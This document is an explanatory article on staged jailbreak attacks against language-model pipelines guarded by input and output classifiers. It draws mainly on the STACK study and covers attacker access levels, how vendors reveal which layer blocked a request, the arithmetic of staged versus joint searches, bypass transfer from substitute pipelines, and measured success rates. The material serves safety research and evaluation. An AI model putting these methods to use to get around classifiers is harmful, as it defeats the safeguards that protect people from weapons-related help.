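# Staged attacks on language models guarded by input and output classifiers

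## How a guarded pipeline handles a request

Large language models can give detailed help with chemistry, biology and computer security, and some of that help would be dangerous if misused. Developers train their models to refuse dangerous requests, but users keep finding ways around this training, known as jailbreaks. Several companies therefore now add classifiers, which are separate and usually smaller models that score text for harm. An input classifier scores the request before the main model answers, and an output classifier scores the answer. The main model and its classifiers form a guarded pipeline. A harmful request gets a useful response only if it passes the input classifier, the main model answers it, and the answer passes the output classifier.

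In a staged attack, the attacker first finds a separate bypass for each layer, which is a change to the request that gets it past that layer. The attacker then combines the bypasses in a single request. In a joint attack, the attacker instead searches from the start for one request that passes all the layers.

The reasoning behind the layers comes from older safety engineering, where it is called defence in depth or the Swiss-cheese model. Every layer has holes, but a hazard gets through only where the holes line up. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) applies this model to the classifiers that Anthropic built around its Claude models. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), on the safeguards for a model with strong hacking abilities, describes a similar stack of trained refusals and classifiers, backed up by detection after the fact.

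### One request, layer by layer

Suppose a user asks how to purify a restricted chemical. The input classifier receives the whole request and nothing else, because there is no answer yet. Sharma and colleagues built their classifier by fine-tuning a language model on synthetic requests, which they generated from a written list of permitted and forbidden topics (the "constitution" in their paper's title). The list permits questions about the properties of household chemicals and forbids questions about purifying restricted ones. If the classifier's score is too high, the pipeline stops and the user gets no answer.

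If the score is low enough, the request goes to the safety-trained model, which may still refuse in a sentence or two of ordinary text. Models have become better at refusing, but some jailbreaks still work. On OpenAI's own jailbreak tests for cybersecurity, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol.

If the model complies, the output classifier scores the answer without seeing the request. The version that Sharma and colleagues trained runs while the answer streams to the user. At each token (a word or a fragment of one), it estimates from the text so far how likely the finished answer is to be harmful, and the pipeline halts the stream once the estimate crosses a threshold. Users don't have to wait for a check of the complete answer, but they keep whatever has already appeared on the screen. The pipeline also has to halt promptly. In one of the team's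 tests, an implementation error let participants receive up to 128 more tokens after the classifier had flagged the answer.

An output classifier that scores an answer without seeing the request can miss harmful content, because an answer in code or in agreed stand-in words can look innocent by itself. Sharma and colleagues addressed this by training the input classifier to block requests that try to set up coded communication. The input classifier therefore partly makes up for a weakness of the output classifier, so the two layers are less independent than the Swiss cheese model suggests.

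This process depends on the classifiers running. Microsoft's *Content filtering overview*, which documents the filters for OpenAI models on the company's Azure cloud service, notes that a request still completes without filtering if the filtering system is down or too slow. The response then includes an error message indicating that it was not filtered.

### The acceptance rule

McKenzie, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2025), in *STACK*, a study of staged attacks from the research organisation FAR.AI and the UK's AI Security Institute, write the arrangement down as a function wrapped around a model. In slightly simplified notation, let q be the request and m(q) the model's answer. The input classifier gives the request a score f(q) between 0 and 1, and the output classifier gives the answer a score g(m(q)) on the same scale. With s as the input threshold and t as the output threshold, the pipeline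 returns m(q) only if

f(q) < s and g(m(q)) < t.

Otherwise it returns nothing.

Because both conditions must hold, either classifier can block the response on its own. A very low score from one cannot offset a high score from the other, as it could if the pipeline averaged them. The second condition depends on m(q), the main model's output, so an attacker can only get text to the output classifier by making the main model produce it.

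The rule treats a refusal by the main model like any other value of m(q), and because a refusal is harmless, it passes. McKenzie and colleagues give scores for a plainly harmful question. The input classifier scored the question 1.0000, above its threshold of about 0.047, which is enough to block it. The main model, given the same question, refused, and the output classifier scored that refusal 0.0007, far below its own threshold of about 0.011. Had the input classifier missed the question, the pipeline would have returned the refusal to the user. The pipeline can therefore return text even when an attack has failed.

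### Thresholds and overrefusal

Both thresholds are far from 0.5, the value a newcomer might guess. A lower threshold catches more harmful requests but also blocks more harmless ones, so the overrefusal rate, the share of harmless requests that a pipeline blocks, limits how low an operator can set the threshold.

Two classifiers in a row have to share the limit on wrongly blocked harmless requests. Suppose the input classifier wrongly blocks 8% of harmless requests and the output classifier wrongly blocks 7.6% of those that remain. Of 1,000 harmless requests, the first blocks 80 and the second blocks about 70 of the other 920, so about 150, or 15%, get no answer. An operator who can tolerate at most 15% could let a single classifier block that many, but with two, each needs a more lenient threshold than it would alone. How much more lenient depends on how much their errors overlap. Two classifiers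 that each block 8% of all harmless requests will together block 8% if they err on the same ones and 16% if they never do.

McKenzie and colleagues capped the share of harmless queries refused at this same 15%. They ran 4,000 harmless queries through the input classifier, had the main model answer them, and ran the output classifier on the answers. They treated every pair of observed scores as a candidate pair of thresholds, discarded those that broke the cap or were needlessly lenient, and chose the remaining pair that divided refusals most evenly between the two classifiers. They call 15% impractically high for most applications and chose it to favour the defender.

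Commercial services set far lower limits on refusals. The classifiers of Sharma and colleagues raised refusals on Anthropic's live traffic by 0.38 percentage points. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, a later Anthropic team, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), judged even this increase enough to limit the classifiers' usefulness in deployment. They compared four systems and set the thresholds of the first two to give a refusal rate of 0.1% on a public collection of chatbot conversations. On production traffic, the four systems refused between 0.036% and 0.073% of requests.

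The 15% and 0.05% rates are not directly comparable, so they don't show a three-hundredfold difference in strictness. The harmless queries in the STACK tests include many that other researchers had collected because language models tend to refuse them by mistake, which raises the rate. The refusals on live traffic include some that were correct. Still, with the same classifiers and traffic, a company that can turn away only one request in two thousand has to set more lenient thresholds than those used in the STACK tests.

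Operators can loosen the constraint by responding to a flag with something milder than a refusal. In the production system that Cunningham and colleagues describe, a classifier that uses very little compute screens all traffic and passes anything suspicious to one that uses more. In a month-long trial, the first classifier flagged about 5.5% of traffic and the whole system refused 0.05%, so only about one flagged exchange in 110 ended in a refusal. A first stage that refused 5.5% of requests outright would be unusable. Anthropic's customers can also soften the refusal itself. The company's developer guide, *Refusals and fallback*, explains how to have a blocked request retried automatically on another model, in some cases a less capable one. A harmless request that trips the classifier then still gets an answer, though a somewhat worse and perhaps slower one.

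False positives still occur, and they seem to be more of a problem in some subjects than in others. The same guide warns that benign security work can trigger the "cyber" category and beneficial life-science work the "bio" category. Anthropic charges for a request blocked before any output only if the block falls in a category where it has measured few false positives. As of September 2026, those categories included biology but not cybersecurity, which suggests that attack and defence are harder to tell apart in cybersecurity than harmful and beneficial work are in biology. OpenAI likewise warns that the checks on Astra can slow or stop legitimate work, including defensive security.

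The other limit is computing power. A large classifier would presumably make fewer mistakes, but it has to run on every request. McKenzie and colleagues required each classifier to be smaller than the model it guards because they expected most operators to do the same to keep answers fast and cheap. Sharma and colleagues' system added 23.7% to the computation needed to run the main model.

### Output classifiers and exchange classifiers

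Some pipelines replace the output classifier with an exchange classifier, which scores the request and the answer together. (McKenzie and colleagues, among others, call it a "transcript classifier".) In the notation above, its score depends on both q and m(q), whereas an output classifier's score depends only on m(q). The version that Cunningham and colleagues built first scores the request alone, as an input classifier would. It then scores the request together with the growing answer after each batch of tokens. Because this one model serves as both input and output classifier, the request has two layers to pass, the exchange classifier and the safety-trained model.

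The two research teams made opposite choices about whether the output classifier sees the request. Cunningham and colleagues included the request so that the classifier could catch answers that look harmless unless read with the question. McKenzie and colleagues withheld it because a bypass that gets a request past the input classifier might also work on any other classifier that processes the same text. When they used a classifier designed to read both the request and the answer, they left the request blank. They still expected real pipelines to include such classifiers as one component, for cases where the answer alone is ambiguous.

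### What counts as a successful attack

In the strict sense, an attack succeeds when the altered request passes every layer and the answer is useful to someone who wanted the original question answered. The second condition matters because attackers sometimes change a request so much that the model can end up answering a safer question instead. If an attacker wanted instructions and received only a history of the subject, the attack failed even though it got past the classifiers.

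McKenzie and colleagues give a judge, OpenAI's GPT-4o, the original question and the pipeline's answer. They leave out the altered request, so it can't mislead the judge. Following grading instructions from StrongREJECT, a benchmark of 313 harmful questions, the judge decides whether the model refused and rates how convincing and how specific the answer is, each from 1 to 5. The researchers count an attack as a success only if the model did not refuse and the answer scores 5 on both scales. In several earlier papers, researchers only searched the answer for stock refusal phrases and counted everything else as a success. The stricter test generally gives lower success rates.

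Anthropic's researchers instead have a language model write a rubric for each question, listing the details that a harmful answer would contain, and a grader awards points for the details it finds. In the tests of Cunningham and colleagues, an answer counts as harmful if it earns at least half the points of an answer from a model without safeguards. A fairly specific answer that scores 4 out of 5 falls short of the STACK threshold but could well meet this one. Both methods use language models as graders, and a high grade does not establish that the information is correct.

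The attack success rate is the share of test questions for which the attacker gets a useful harmful answer. In the STACK tests, a question counts as answered if any of the attacker's many attempts succeeds, so a pipeline can block nearly everything an attacker sends and still have a high attack success rate.

### What the attacker can see

How hard a pipeline is to attack depends partly on what each query reveals. McKenzie and colleagues sort attackers by whether they can tell the layers apart, and separately by how much of each layer's workings they can see.

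| Access | What a query reveals | What sight of scores adds |
|---|---|---|
| Separable | The decision of any single layer, which the attacker can query alone | How close that layer came to its threshold |
| Semi-separable | Whether the pipeline answered and, if not, which layer blocked the request | A score or grade from the classifiers along the way |
| Inseparable | Only whether the pipeline answered | One overall score for the request |

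An attacker with a copy of a classifier's weights can calculate both the score it gives a text and how each small change to the text would change that score.

Semi-separable access without scores is the realistic case for a commercial service, and McKenzie and colleagues run their main tests under it. Services often deliberately reveal what stopped a request, because a developer whose application gets no answer needs to know whether to rephrase the request, try another model or look for a bug. Anthropic's *Handle streaming refusals* lists three formats: a classifier's block arrives with its own machine-readable code, a request that fails basic validation produces an error, and a refusal by the model itself comes back as normal text. A program can therefore tell them apart without interpreting the text. A block may also come before any output or partway through the answer, and in a pipeline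 with separate input and output classifiers, this timing suggests which one acted.

Microsoft's service makes it even clearer whether the request or the answer was blocked. A blocked request returns an error, while a blocked answer returns a response with a finishing code that indicates a filter intervened. According to Microsoft's description of its default policies, the error also includes the category of harm. OpenAI's products can be less explicit. OpenAI's *Additional safety checks for biological and cybersecurity requests* tells users that an answer may pause for an automated check, after which it either continues or does not appear.

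Scores are rarer, but some services return coarse ones. Microsoft's filters sort content into four severity levels, from safe to high, and include the level in annotations to the response, even for safe content. The developer who calls the service receives these annotations, but a user of a chatbot built on it sees only what the developer chooses to show. Two attackers on the same pipeline can therefore have different levels of access.

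As McKenzie and colleagues point out, an attacker with fully separable access to a commercial pipeline could query the bare model and would have no need to get past the classifiers. Separable access to a single classifier is common, though. OpenAI's *Safety best practices* describes a free moderation service that developers can call on its own, and they can also request moderation scores along with generated text. OpenAI lists both options apart from the safeguards it applies itself, so neither gives a direct view of the classifiers around its own models. But if an application relies on the moderation service as its only filter, anyone with an account can query the same filter. Attackers can also download open-weight classifiers and assemble their own pipeline, which gives them complete access to a stand-in even when they can learn almost nothing from the real target.

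At the other extreme, inseparable access requires every kind of block to look the same from outside and take the same amount of time. McKenzie and colleagues doubt that developers can fully achieve this, because an attacker can guess from a quick refusal that an early layer blocked the request.

None of these levels determines how many queries an attacker can make. OpenAI sorts requests to GPT-5 by risk, and an organisation that repeatedly reaches the high thresholds gets an error and an email warning. If the requests continue, usually for more than seven days, the organisation loses access to the model.

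## Why attacking one layer at a time can be cheaper

A staged attack saves work because the attacker can keep whatever already succeeds. Suppose, for illustration, that an attacker tries altered versions of a harmful request at random. One version in 100 passes the input classifier, one in 50 gets the safety-trained model to comply, and one in 20 leads to an answer that passes the output classifier. If passing one layer doesn't change a version's chance of passing the next, then one version in 100 × 50 × 20, or one in 100,000, passes all three layers, and the attacker needs about 100,000 tries on average to find one.

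An attacker who works on one layer at a time needs about 100 tries to find a change that gets the request past the input classifier. The attacker keeps that change and varies the rest of the request until the model complies, which takes about 50 more tries. Getting past the output classifier takes about 20 more. The total is about 170 tries, almost 600 times fewer than before.

If the chances of passing the three layers are a, b and c, a blind search for one request that passes them all takes 1/(abc) tries on average, while a staged search, which handles each layer separately, takes 1/a + 1/b + 1/c. Each new layer multiplies the number of tries in a blind search but only adds to the number in a staged search. A fourth layer that one version in 20 passes would raise the blind search from 100,000 tries to two million and the staged search from 170 to 190.

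Simon (1962), in *The Architecture of Complexity*, described a similar effect with two imaginary watchmakers who build watches of about 1,000 parts and are often interrupted by phone calls. One loses the whole unfinished watch at every interruption. The other builds stable sub-assemblies of about ten parts and loses only the one in progress. Simon estimated that the watchmaker without sub-assemblies takes about 4,000 times as long per watch if the chance of an interruption is 1% for each part added. In a staged attack, a bypass that keeps working is like a finished sub-assembly, because the attacker doesn't have to find it again when an attempt on another layer fails.

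Layered defences can still work well against attackers who don't target each layer separately. *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* (Luo, 2026) tested 19 attacks against 15 defences under controlled query budgets, combining defences within and across pipeline stages. Well-chosen combinations provided substantial safety with little loss of usefulness. The attacks were all direct and confined to a single message.

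How hard each layer is to pass matters more than the number of layers. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026) compares seven safeguards. A guard classifier cut one attack's success rate from 74% to 3%, another safeguard lowered it to 65%, and the other five made no clear difference. A layer that nearly every request passes adds almost no work to either kind of search.

A staged attack would have no advantage against a single layer as strong as the three layers in the example combined. If that layer let through one version in 100,000, a staged attacker would need 100,000 tries, the same as a blind attacker, because there would be no separate layers to defeat one at a time.

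### Layers that fail together

The example assumes that the layers are independent, but real layers often aren't. Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, measured how often errors overlap in gates that decide whether an AI agent may carry out a proposed action, such as deleting a database. Two language models acting as judges each missed 10.5% of the 560 actions they should have blocked. Both missed the same action 5.2% of the time, compared with the roughly 1.1% expected if their errors had been independent.

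If these figures are read as chances per try, attacking one layer at a time saves nothing. At 5.2%, a blind search for something that passes both judges takes about 19 tries, and two separate searches at 10.5% each also take about 19 in total. Yang found a different pattern when one of the judges worked alongside a fixed list of rules. The list missed 13.4% on its own, but the pair missed 1.3%, close to the 1.4% that independence predicts. Against that pair, a blind search would take about 80 tries and separate searches about 17 in total. Making layers different from one another therefore increases the number of tries a blind attacker needs but has little effect on a staged attacker, who deals with each layer separately anyway.

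This conversion into tries is only illustrative, since Yang used a fixed set of actions and no attacker who adapted to the gates. The averages may also understate the saving on any single question. If some questions get past every layer easily and others hardly ever do, the layers will seem to fail together across the set, even if they act independently on each question. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* gives some support for this. Adjusting for how easily the undefended model answered each question removed 71% of the association among pairs that did not include the guard classifier. Yang's estimates of the share due to difficulty run from 32% to 62%, depending on the method.

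### What the saving depends on

Even with independent layers, the number of tries falls from 100,000 to 170 only if the attacker can tell which layer blocked a request, a bypass found for one request works on others, each layer lets enough through for the attacker to learn from, and the bypasses still work when combined.

Attacking one layer at a time takes fewer tries only if the attacker can tell which layer blocked a request. Otherwise, a version that passes the input classifier but fails at the model looks the same as one the input classifier blocks, so the attacker doesn't know which version to keep and again needs about 100,000 tries. Suppose instead that the attacker can recognise a block by the output classifier but can't distinguish input classifier blocks from model refusals. Getting past the first two layers together then takes 100 × 50 = 5,000 tries, and the output classifier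 takes another 20. The total is 5,020 tries, compared with 170 when the attacker can tell all three layers apart.

Reusing bypasses helps most when an attacker has many questions. If all three bypasses work on every question, 100 questions take about 270 tries, with 170 for the first question and one for each of the others. If the two classifier bypasses carry over but the attacker has to find a new way past the model each time, the total is 120 + 100 × 50, or 5,120. If nothing carries over, the total is 17,000, still far below the ten million tries that 100 blind searches would take. McKenzie and colleagues' attack fits the middle case, since they look for classifier bypasses that work across questions and reword each question separately for the main model.

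A universal bypass, one that works on many different requests without being rebuilt, is presumably rarer than a bypass for a single question. If one candidate in 2,000 works universally and one in 100 works on a given question, searching for a universal bypass takes fewer tries on average only when the attacker has more than 20 questions.

Even for a single question, attacking one layer at a time saves tries only if some bypasses can be reused. The request keeps changing while the attacker looks for a way past the model, so the bypass for the input classifier has to keep working as the wording changes. Otherwise, every new version would have to get past the input classifier afresh. Getting past the model would then take 100 × 50 = 5,000 tries and getting past the output classifier another 100 × 20 = 2,000, about 7,000 in all. If the bypass for the model also failed whenever the wording changed,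 the total would go back up to 100,000.

The assumption that each layer lets enough through fails when one layer is very strong. Suppose only one version in a million passed the output classifier. The staged search would take just over a million tries and the blind search five billion. The ratio between them would be larger than before, but both searches might take more tries than an attacker could send. If a layer let nothing through, neither search would succeed.

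An attacker also learns from successes. The invented example assumes random guessing, but a real attacker builds new versions from those that did well. Hu, Li and colleagues (2026) studied an attacking model that keeps learning during the attack. In *Red-TTT*, they point out that a plain verdict of success or failure gives the model almost nothing to learn from on hard requests, because nearly every verdict is "failure", so they used graded scores instead. If attackers see only pass or block, a staged attacker in the invented example gets a first success to learn from after about 100 tries, and a joint attacker after about 100,000.

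Finally, the bypasses have to work in combination. Suppose that only one combination in ten still works once all three bypasses are in the same request. An attacker who started again after each failure would need about 1,700 tries. Finding three bypasses for each layer instead takes about 510 tries and gives 27 possible combinations. Testing about ten of these would usually be enough, so interference on this scale roughly triples the original number of tries. If the bypasses for two layers always stopped each other from working, the attacker would have to search for a way past those two layers together. McKenzie and colleagues did see interference, and they tested several combinations on the whole pipeline before choosing the best.

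### Why order matters

An attacker who can query only the whole pipeline has to attack the layers mostly in order. When the input classifier blocks a request, the main model never answers it, so the attacker learns nothing about how the model or the output classifier would have treated it.

Suppose the attacker in the invented example started with the output classifier. Only one version in 100 gets past the input classifier, and the model complies with one in 50 of those, so a harmful answer reaches the output classifier once in 5,000 tries. The attacker needs about 20 such answers to find one that passes, which again comes to 100,000 tries. If the attacker already has the first two bypasses, every try produces a harmful answer, so about 20 tries are enough.

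The order in which an attacker works on the layers matters only for bypasses developed from the target's responses. McKenzie and colleagues reworded questions for the main model with an existing method that needs no feedback from the target, so they could apply it before searching for a way past the input classifier. An attacker with separable access, who can query each layer alone, could work on the layers in any order or at the same time.

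In *PRP*, Mangaokar, Hooda and colleagues (2024) used an early, two-step form of the staged attack on models protected only by an output classifier.

Counting tries also leaves out how much computing each one takes. Testing the output classifier takes more than testing the input classifier because the main model must first write an answer. McKenzie and colleagues spent 71 GPU-hours (hours of work by one high-end AI chip) on the input classifier and 436 on the output classifier. They also ran more searches against the output classifier, so generating answers explains only part of the gap. The total, 507 GPU-hours, cost about $1,000 at the cloud prices of the time, not counting considerable trial and error with the settings. An attacker on a commercial service would pay for queries instead and risk losing the account.

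### Joint attacks

The 100,000 tries in the example are for the crudest joint attack, which guesses at random and learns nothing from its failures. Better joint attacks exist, such as the one in *DualBreach* (Huang, Xiu and colleagues, 2025), which adjusts requests against a model and its classifier at the same time and uses a stand-in for classifiers whose workings the attacker can't see.

A joint attacker who can see scores can tell when a change has brought a request closer to passing, even if every version still fails. This can greatly reduce the number of tries. The attacker also judges each change by its effect on the whole request, so any interference between bypasses shows up during the search rather than when they are combined at the end. But the attacker needs scores from the target or has to build a stand-in that behaves like it. In the staged attack of McKenzie and colleagues,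 the attacker only needs to know which layer blocked each request.

*Red-TTT* shows how much learning can help an attacker that treats the target as a whole. At 120 tries per question, Hu and colleagues raised average success against four unguarded models from 55.9% with plain repeated sampling to 72.4% with learning. The only guards they tested were input classifiers, and against one model behind these, learning raised success from 45.5–50.5% to 59–63%. The classifier that scored these attacks had also helped guide them. An independent judge gave lower rates for the answers it rescored, but the learning attacker still did better than repeated sampling. The lack of an output classifier probably helped the attacker too, because once a request passed the input classifier, the attacker could read and grade the model's whole reply, even if it was only partly harmful. An output classifier would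 have blocked many of these partly harmful replies, which are the most useful to learn from.

It isn't clear how a good joint attack would compare with a staged one on the same pipeline. McKenzie and colleagues tried ready-made attacks on the whole pipeline. The best of these got no useful answers from their strongest pipeline on ClearHarm, a set of plainly harmful questions about weapons, while their staged attack succeeded on 71% of the questions. But the ready-made attacks did not adapt to the pipeline's responses, so they were a weak form of joint attack.

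### Bypasses developed on a substitute

An attacker who can't tell the target's layers apart can build a substitute pipeline, develop bypasses there and then try them on the target. Only the attacker sees the attempts that fail on the substitute. A bypass is said to transfer if it works on a system other than the one it was developed on.

Developing bypasses on a substitute can reduce the number of tries on the target even if most of those bypasses don't transfer. Suppose, in the invented example, that one in five of the bypasses developed for each classifier works on the target, and that getting past the main model still takes 50 tries. The attacker then needs about 5 × 50 × 5 = 1,250 tries on the target for a first success, even if every failure looks the same. After that, the attacker has a working pair of classifier bypasses, so later questions take about 50 tries each. The search on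 the substitute is additional, but it takes only computing time.

McKenzie and colleagues tested this approach with a substitute whose classifiers used a different underlying model and much simpler instructions than the target's. The attack succeeded on 33% of the ClearHarm questions, a little under half the rate of the attack developed on the target itself. It took 15 GPU-hours (about $30), compared with 507 GPU-hours for the attack developed on the target. It was cheaper partly because the researchers could see the substitute's scores, which guide a search better than a bare pass or block. They could also test its output classifier directly, without having the main model write an answer each time. Each question then needed only 40 queries to the target, which makes the attack harder to spot in a commercial service's records.

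The 33% figure probably overstates how often the attack would succeed for someone who can see only whether the pipeline answered. To save time, the researchers chose the best bypasses by testing them on the target's individual classifiers, which such an attacker could not do. They note that the attacker could instead test pairs of bypasses on the full pipeline, though this would take more queries. Some output classifiers, including Anthropic's, read the answer as it streams. The researchers could not get a bypass to transfer in a form that would work on this kind of classifier, and they expect this version of their attack to fail against one.

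## Success rates measured on open pipelines

McKenzie and colleagues measured the 71% and 33% success rates on pipelines they built from open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. They first released the study in June 2025 and published it at AAAI, a large AI conference, in March 2026. The main model was Qwen3-14B, a 14-billion-parameter chat model from Alibaba, with its step-by-step reasoning switched off. The researchers guarded it with six classifiers in turn, each of which checked both requests and answers.

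Four of the classifiers are guard models, trained to flag harmful text: Meta's Llama Guard 3 and Llama Guard 4, Google's ShieldGemma, and WildGuard from the Allen Institute for AI. The other two, Qwen3 and Google's Gemma 2, are general chat models that the researchers turned into classifiers by prompting alone. They gave the model instructions and a few worked examples, then asked it whether a text was harmful. The score was the probability of "yes" relative to "no". All six classifiers are small, with 7 to 12 billion parameters.

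Every pipeline could refuse at most 15% of harmless requests, so a classifier couldn't do better in the comparison simply by blocking more of everything.

### StrongREJECT and ClearHarm

The StrongREJECT questions range from illegal goods and violence to hate speech and disinformation. Many such questions are dual-use, meaning someone with a legitimate purpose could ask for much the same information. *ClearHarm* (Hollinsworth, McKenzie and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a request for a bot that posts hate speech. Without the word "hate", any developer would allow the request, yet the answer would still help someone who wanted to spread hate speech. An attack that rewords requests can therefore score well by turning a forbidden question into a permitted one, and a classifier that lets the new question through hasn't clearly made a mistake.

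Hollinsworth and colleagues built ClearHarm to avoid this problem. It has 179 questions about biological, chemical, nuclear and conventional weapons and about malicious code. The researchers wanted every answer to be useful only for harm, so that a model should refuse the question however someone words it. They had Claude 3.7 Sonnet write the questions.

### Ordinary attacks on six classifiers

Before trying a staged attack, McKenzie and colleagues ran three published attacks on each pipeline. PAP rewords a request using persuasion techniques from social science. ReNeLLM rewrites it and places it inside a routine task, such as completing a piece of text. Best-of-N sends many randomly garbled versions of the request. The researchers allowed 40 tries per question for PAP, 200 for ReNeLLM and 1,000 for Best-of-N. The table gives the share of questions on which at least one try succeeded.

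| Classifier | PAP, StrongREJECT | ReNeLLM, StrongREJECT | Best-of-N, StrongREJECT | PAP, ClearHarm | ReNeLLM, ClearHarm | Best-of-N, ClearHarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 65% | 76% | 25% | 99% | 100% | 62% |
| Llama Guard 4 | 57% | 0% | 0% | 84% | 28% | 4% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 47% | 1% | 0% | 77% | 42% | 3% |
| WildGuard | 41% | 4% | 0% | 64% | 100% | 4% |
| Prompted Qwen3 | 33% | 20% | 3% | 1% | 9% | 0% |
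| ShieldGemma | 24% | 2% | 1% | 13% | 1% | 1% |
| Prompted Gemma 2 | 12% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The prompted Gemma 2 did best throughout, which is surprising because Google made ShieldGemma by training the same underlying model for this job. The instructions may partly explain the result. They tell the classifier to ignore any purpose the user claims, and one of the worked examples is a harmful request presented as academic research. PAP relies on this sort of framing, so the test may have favoured the prompted classifiers a little. But Qwen3 had the same instructions and examples and still let PAP through on 33% of the StrongREJECT questions. Gemma 2 also stopped ReNeLLM and Best-of-N, which disguise requests differently.

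No single attack gives a reliable ranking of the classifiers. WildGuard stopped ReNeLLM on 96% of the StrongREJECT questions but on none of the ClearHarm questions, which are about weapons. A developer who tested WildGuard against ReNeLLM only on StrongREJECT would have missed this failure. On StrongREJECT, PAP was the strongest attack against every guarded pipeline, but ReNeLLM did better against the model without classifiers.

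Hollinsworth and colleagues describe ClearHarm as harder for attackers than earlier question sets. In these results, it was harder only against the better classifiers. With no classifier, all three attacks did better on ClearHarm than on StrongREJECT, and PAP also did better on ClearHarm against Llama Guard 3, Llama Guard 4 and WildGuard. PAP's success rate against these three classifiers was a similar share of its unguarded rate on both sets, between 63% and 88% on StrongREJECT and between 65% and 85% on ClearHarm, so the classifiers weren't necessarily worse at spotting weapons questions. The main difference was that the unguarded model gave more top-scoring answers to ClearHarm questions. One possible reason is that a top score requires full marks for specificity, which a set of instructions may earn more easily than a piece of propaganda.

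The other three classifiers did much better on ClearHarm than on StrongREJECT. Against them, PAP kept 18% to 51% of its unguarded success rate on StrongREJECT but at most 13% on ClearHarm. This fits the argument about dual-use questions. Rewording may make a question about hate speech acceptable, but a good classifier can still recognise a question about making a nerve agent, which is dangerous in any wording.

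Xin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Jailbreaking Attacks vs. Content Safety Filters*, viewed classifiers more favourably. They ran ten published attacks against six filters, most of them older than those in the table, and found that at least one filter could detect nearly every attack. PAP was not among the ten. The two filters that caught the most attacks also flagged harmless requests. PromptGuard flagged all of the harmless requests in the test, and OpenAI's o3 reasoning model, acting as a classifier, flagged 14%, close to the 15% limit in the STACK tests.

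Xin and colleagues' main measure, the pass rate, also differs from an attack success rate. It is the share of harmful requests for which the filter flags neither the request nor the answer, whether or not the answer is useful. One attack on a small Qwen model never produced a harmful answer, yet it had a pass rate of 27% against OpenAI's moderation filter. Presumably the model refused or answered off topic, so its output contained nothing for the filter to flag.

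### The staged attack

McKenzie and colleagues ran the staged attack against the strongest of these pipelines, the one with the prompted Gemma 2. On ClearHarm, the attack succeeded 71% of the time with semi-separable access and 33% of the time by transfer.

PAP is a fair comparison for the 71% because the staged attack also used PAP to get past the main model, with the same 40 tries per question, judge and pipeline. The difference between PAP's 0% and the staged attack's 71% therefore comes from the two classifier bypasses. Adding the bypasses made the attack less successful than plain PAP when no classifiers were present, but they more than made up for this when classifiers were present.

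The 40 tries cover only the last stage, however. The attacker had already sent the pipeline a very large number of requests while searching for the two bypasses, and nobody allowed PAP as many. But the search happens only once, and the researchers developed the bypasses on question sets other than ClearHarm, so the 71% is evidence that one pair of bypasses can work on questions it wasn't built on.

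The 71% is also the best of four results. The researchers chose four promising combinations from many candidate bypasses and ran each on the ClearHarm questions, and the success rates differed noticeably. Someone who runs the procedure once and gets a single combination should expect less than 71%. The figure is realistic for a persistent attacker, who can test four combinations and keep the best one, as the researchers did.

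Choosing the best of four combinations on the same questions used for the final score also inflates that score slightly, because the highest result is partly due to luck. With 179 questions, the standard error of a 71% rate is about 3.4 percentage points. If all four combinations had been equally good, picking the highest would have added about that much on average. Since they did differ, luck probably added less. Ordinary sampling error is larger, with a 95% interval of roughly seven points either way for both the 71% and the 33%.

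The attack also worked when McKenzie and colleagues repeated it with the larger Qwen3-32B, Meta's Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 itself as the main model, and when they tested it on StrongREJECT. It seemed slightly more effective on the Qwen models. In the least favourable setting, it still succeeded on more than 30% of the questions, again with four combinations to choose from.

The 33% success rate warrants more caution because the researchers used the target's individual classifiers to help choose the transferred bypasses. They had ten candidates for each classifier, or 100 possible pairs. An attacker who could query only the whole pipeline would struggle to judge a pair from a single trial, because even a good pair fails on most tries.

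### Forty tries per question

Because one success in 40 tries is enough, 71% is not the chance that a given request gets through. If each try has a chance p of success and the tries are independent, the chance that at least one of K tries succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)^K.

With K = 40, a p of just over 3% is enough to give 71%.

The same formula shows how allowing 40 tries can hide differences between classifiers. Llama Guard 4 lowered PAP's success rate on ClearHarm only from 99% to 84%. If all questions were equally hard, those rates would correspond to about 11% and 4.5% per try, so the classifier would have more than halved the attacker's chance of success on each try. The transferred attack's 33% would correspond to about 1% per try.

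The 3% estimate is too low because questions are not equally hard. In the most uneven case, attacks would succeed on every try for 71% of the questions and never for the other 29%. The average chance per try would then be 71%, and the last 39 tries on each question would be unnecessary. The true average must lie between 3% and 71%. Whatever the pattern, at least 1.8% of all tries succeeded, since 71% of the questions had at least one success in 40 tries.

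The unevenness across questions matters most for predicting how often an attacker who makes more tries would succeed. Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, assume that the chance of success per try varies across questions according to a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves for quantities between 0 and 1. They show that, after many tries N, the share of questions still unanswered falls in proportion to N^(−α). When many questions are close to impossible, α is small and extra tries help slowly. Using 100 tries per question, their method predicted success rates after 1,000 tries with an average error of less than two percentage points, compared with about 12 for a simpler estimate.

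If α were 0.4 for the staged attack, a value that Feng and colleagues use in a simulation, the success rate of 71% after 40 tries would rise to about 78% after 80 tries and 88% after 400. If the questions were all equally hard, it would rise to 92% and practically 100%. In either case, more tries would raise the success rate above 71%, unless the attack can never succeed on the remaining questions.

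Much of an attack's apparent success can come from repetition alone. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) put 160 supposedly harmful questions from an earlier study to one of Meta's Llama 2 models without any disguise. In the earlier study, the success rate was 31% with one answer per question. With 50 answers per question and a setting that makes the answers more random, at least one answer counted as a success for 83% of the questions. The best of 17 jailbreaks in the earlier study had reached 88%. The two studies used different judges, and many of the questions weren't really harmful, but the comparison suggests that the jailbreak added little beyond what asking the same question repeatedly could achieve.

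Repetition alone doesn't explain the STACK result. PAP also had 40 tries per question against the prompted Gemma 2 pipeline and never succeeded. Best-of-N, which Chouldechova and colleagues recommend as an even tougher baseline than repeating the same question, failed in all 1,000 tries. But PAP's zero success rate is weaker evidence of safety than it looks. Forty tries on each of 179 questions make 7,160 tries. If they were independent, 7,160 failures would be compatible with a true success rate of up to about one in 2,400. At that rate, 1,000 rewordings per question would succeed on about a third of the questions.

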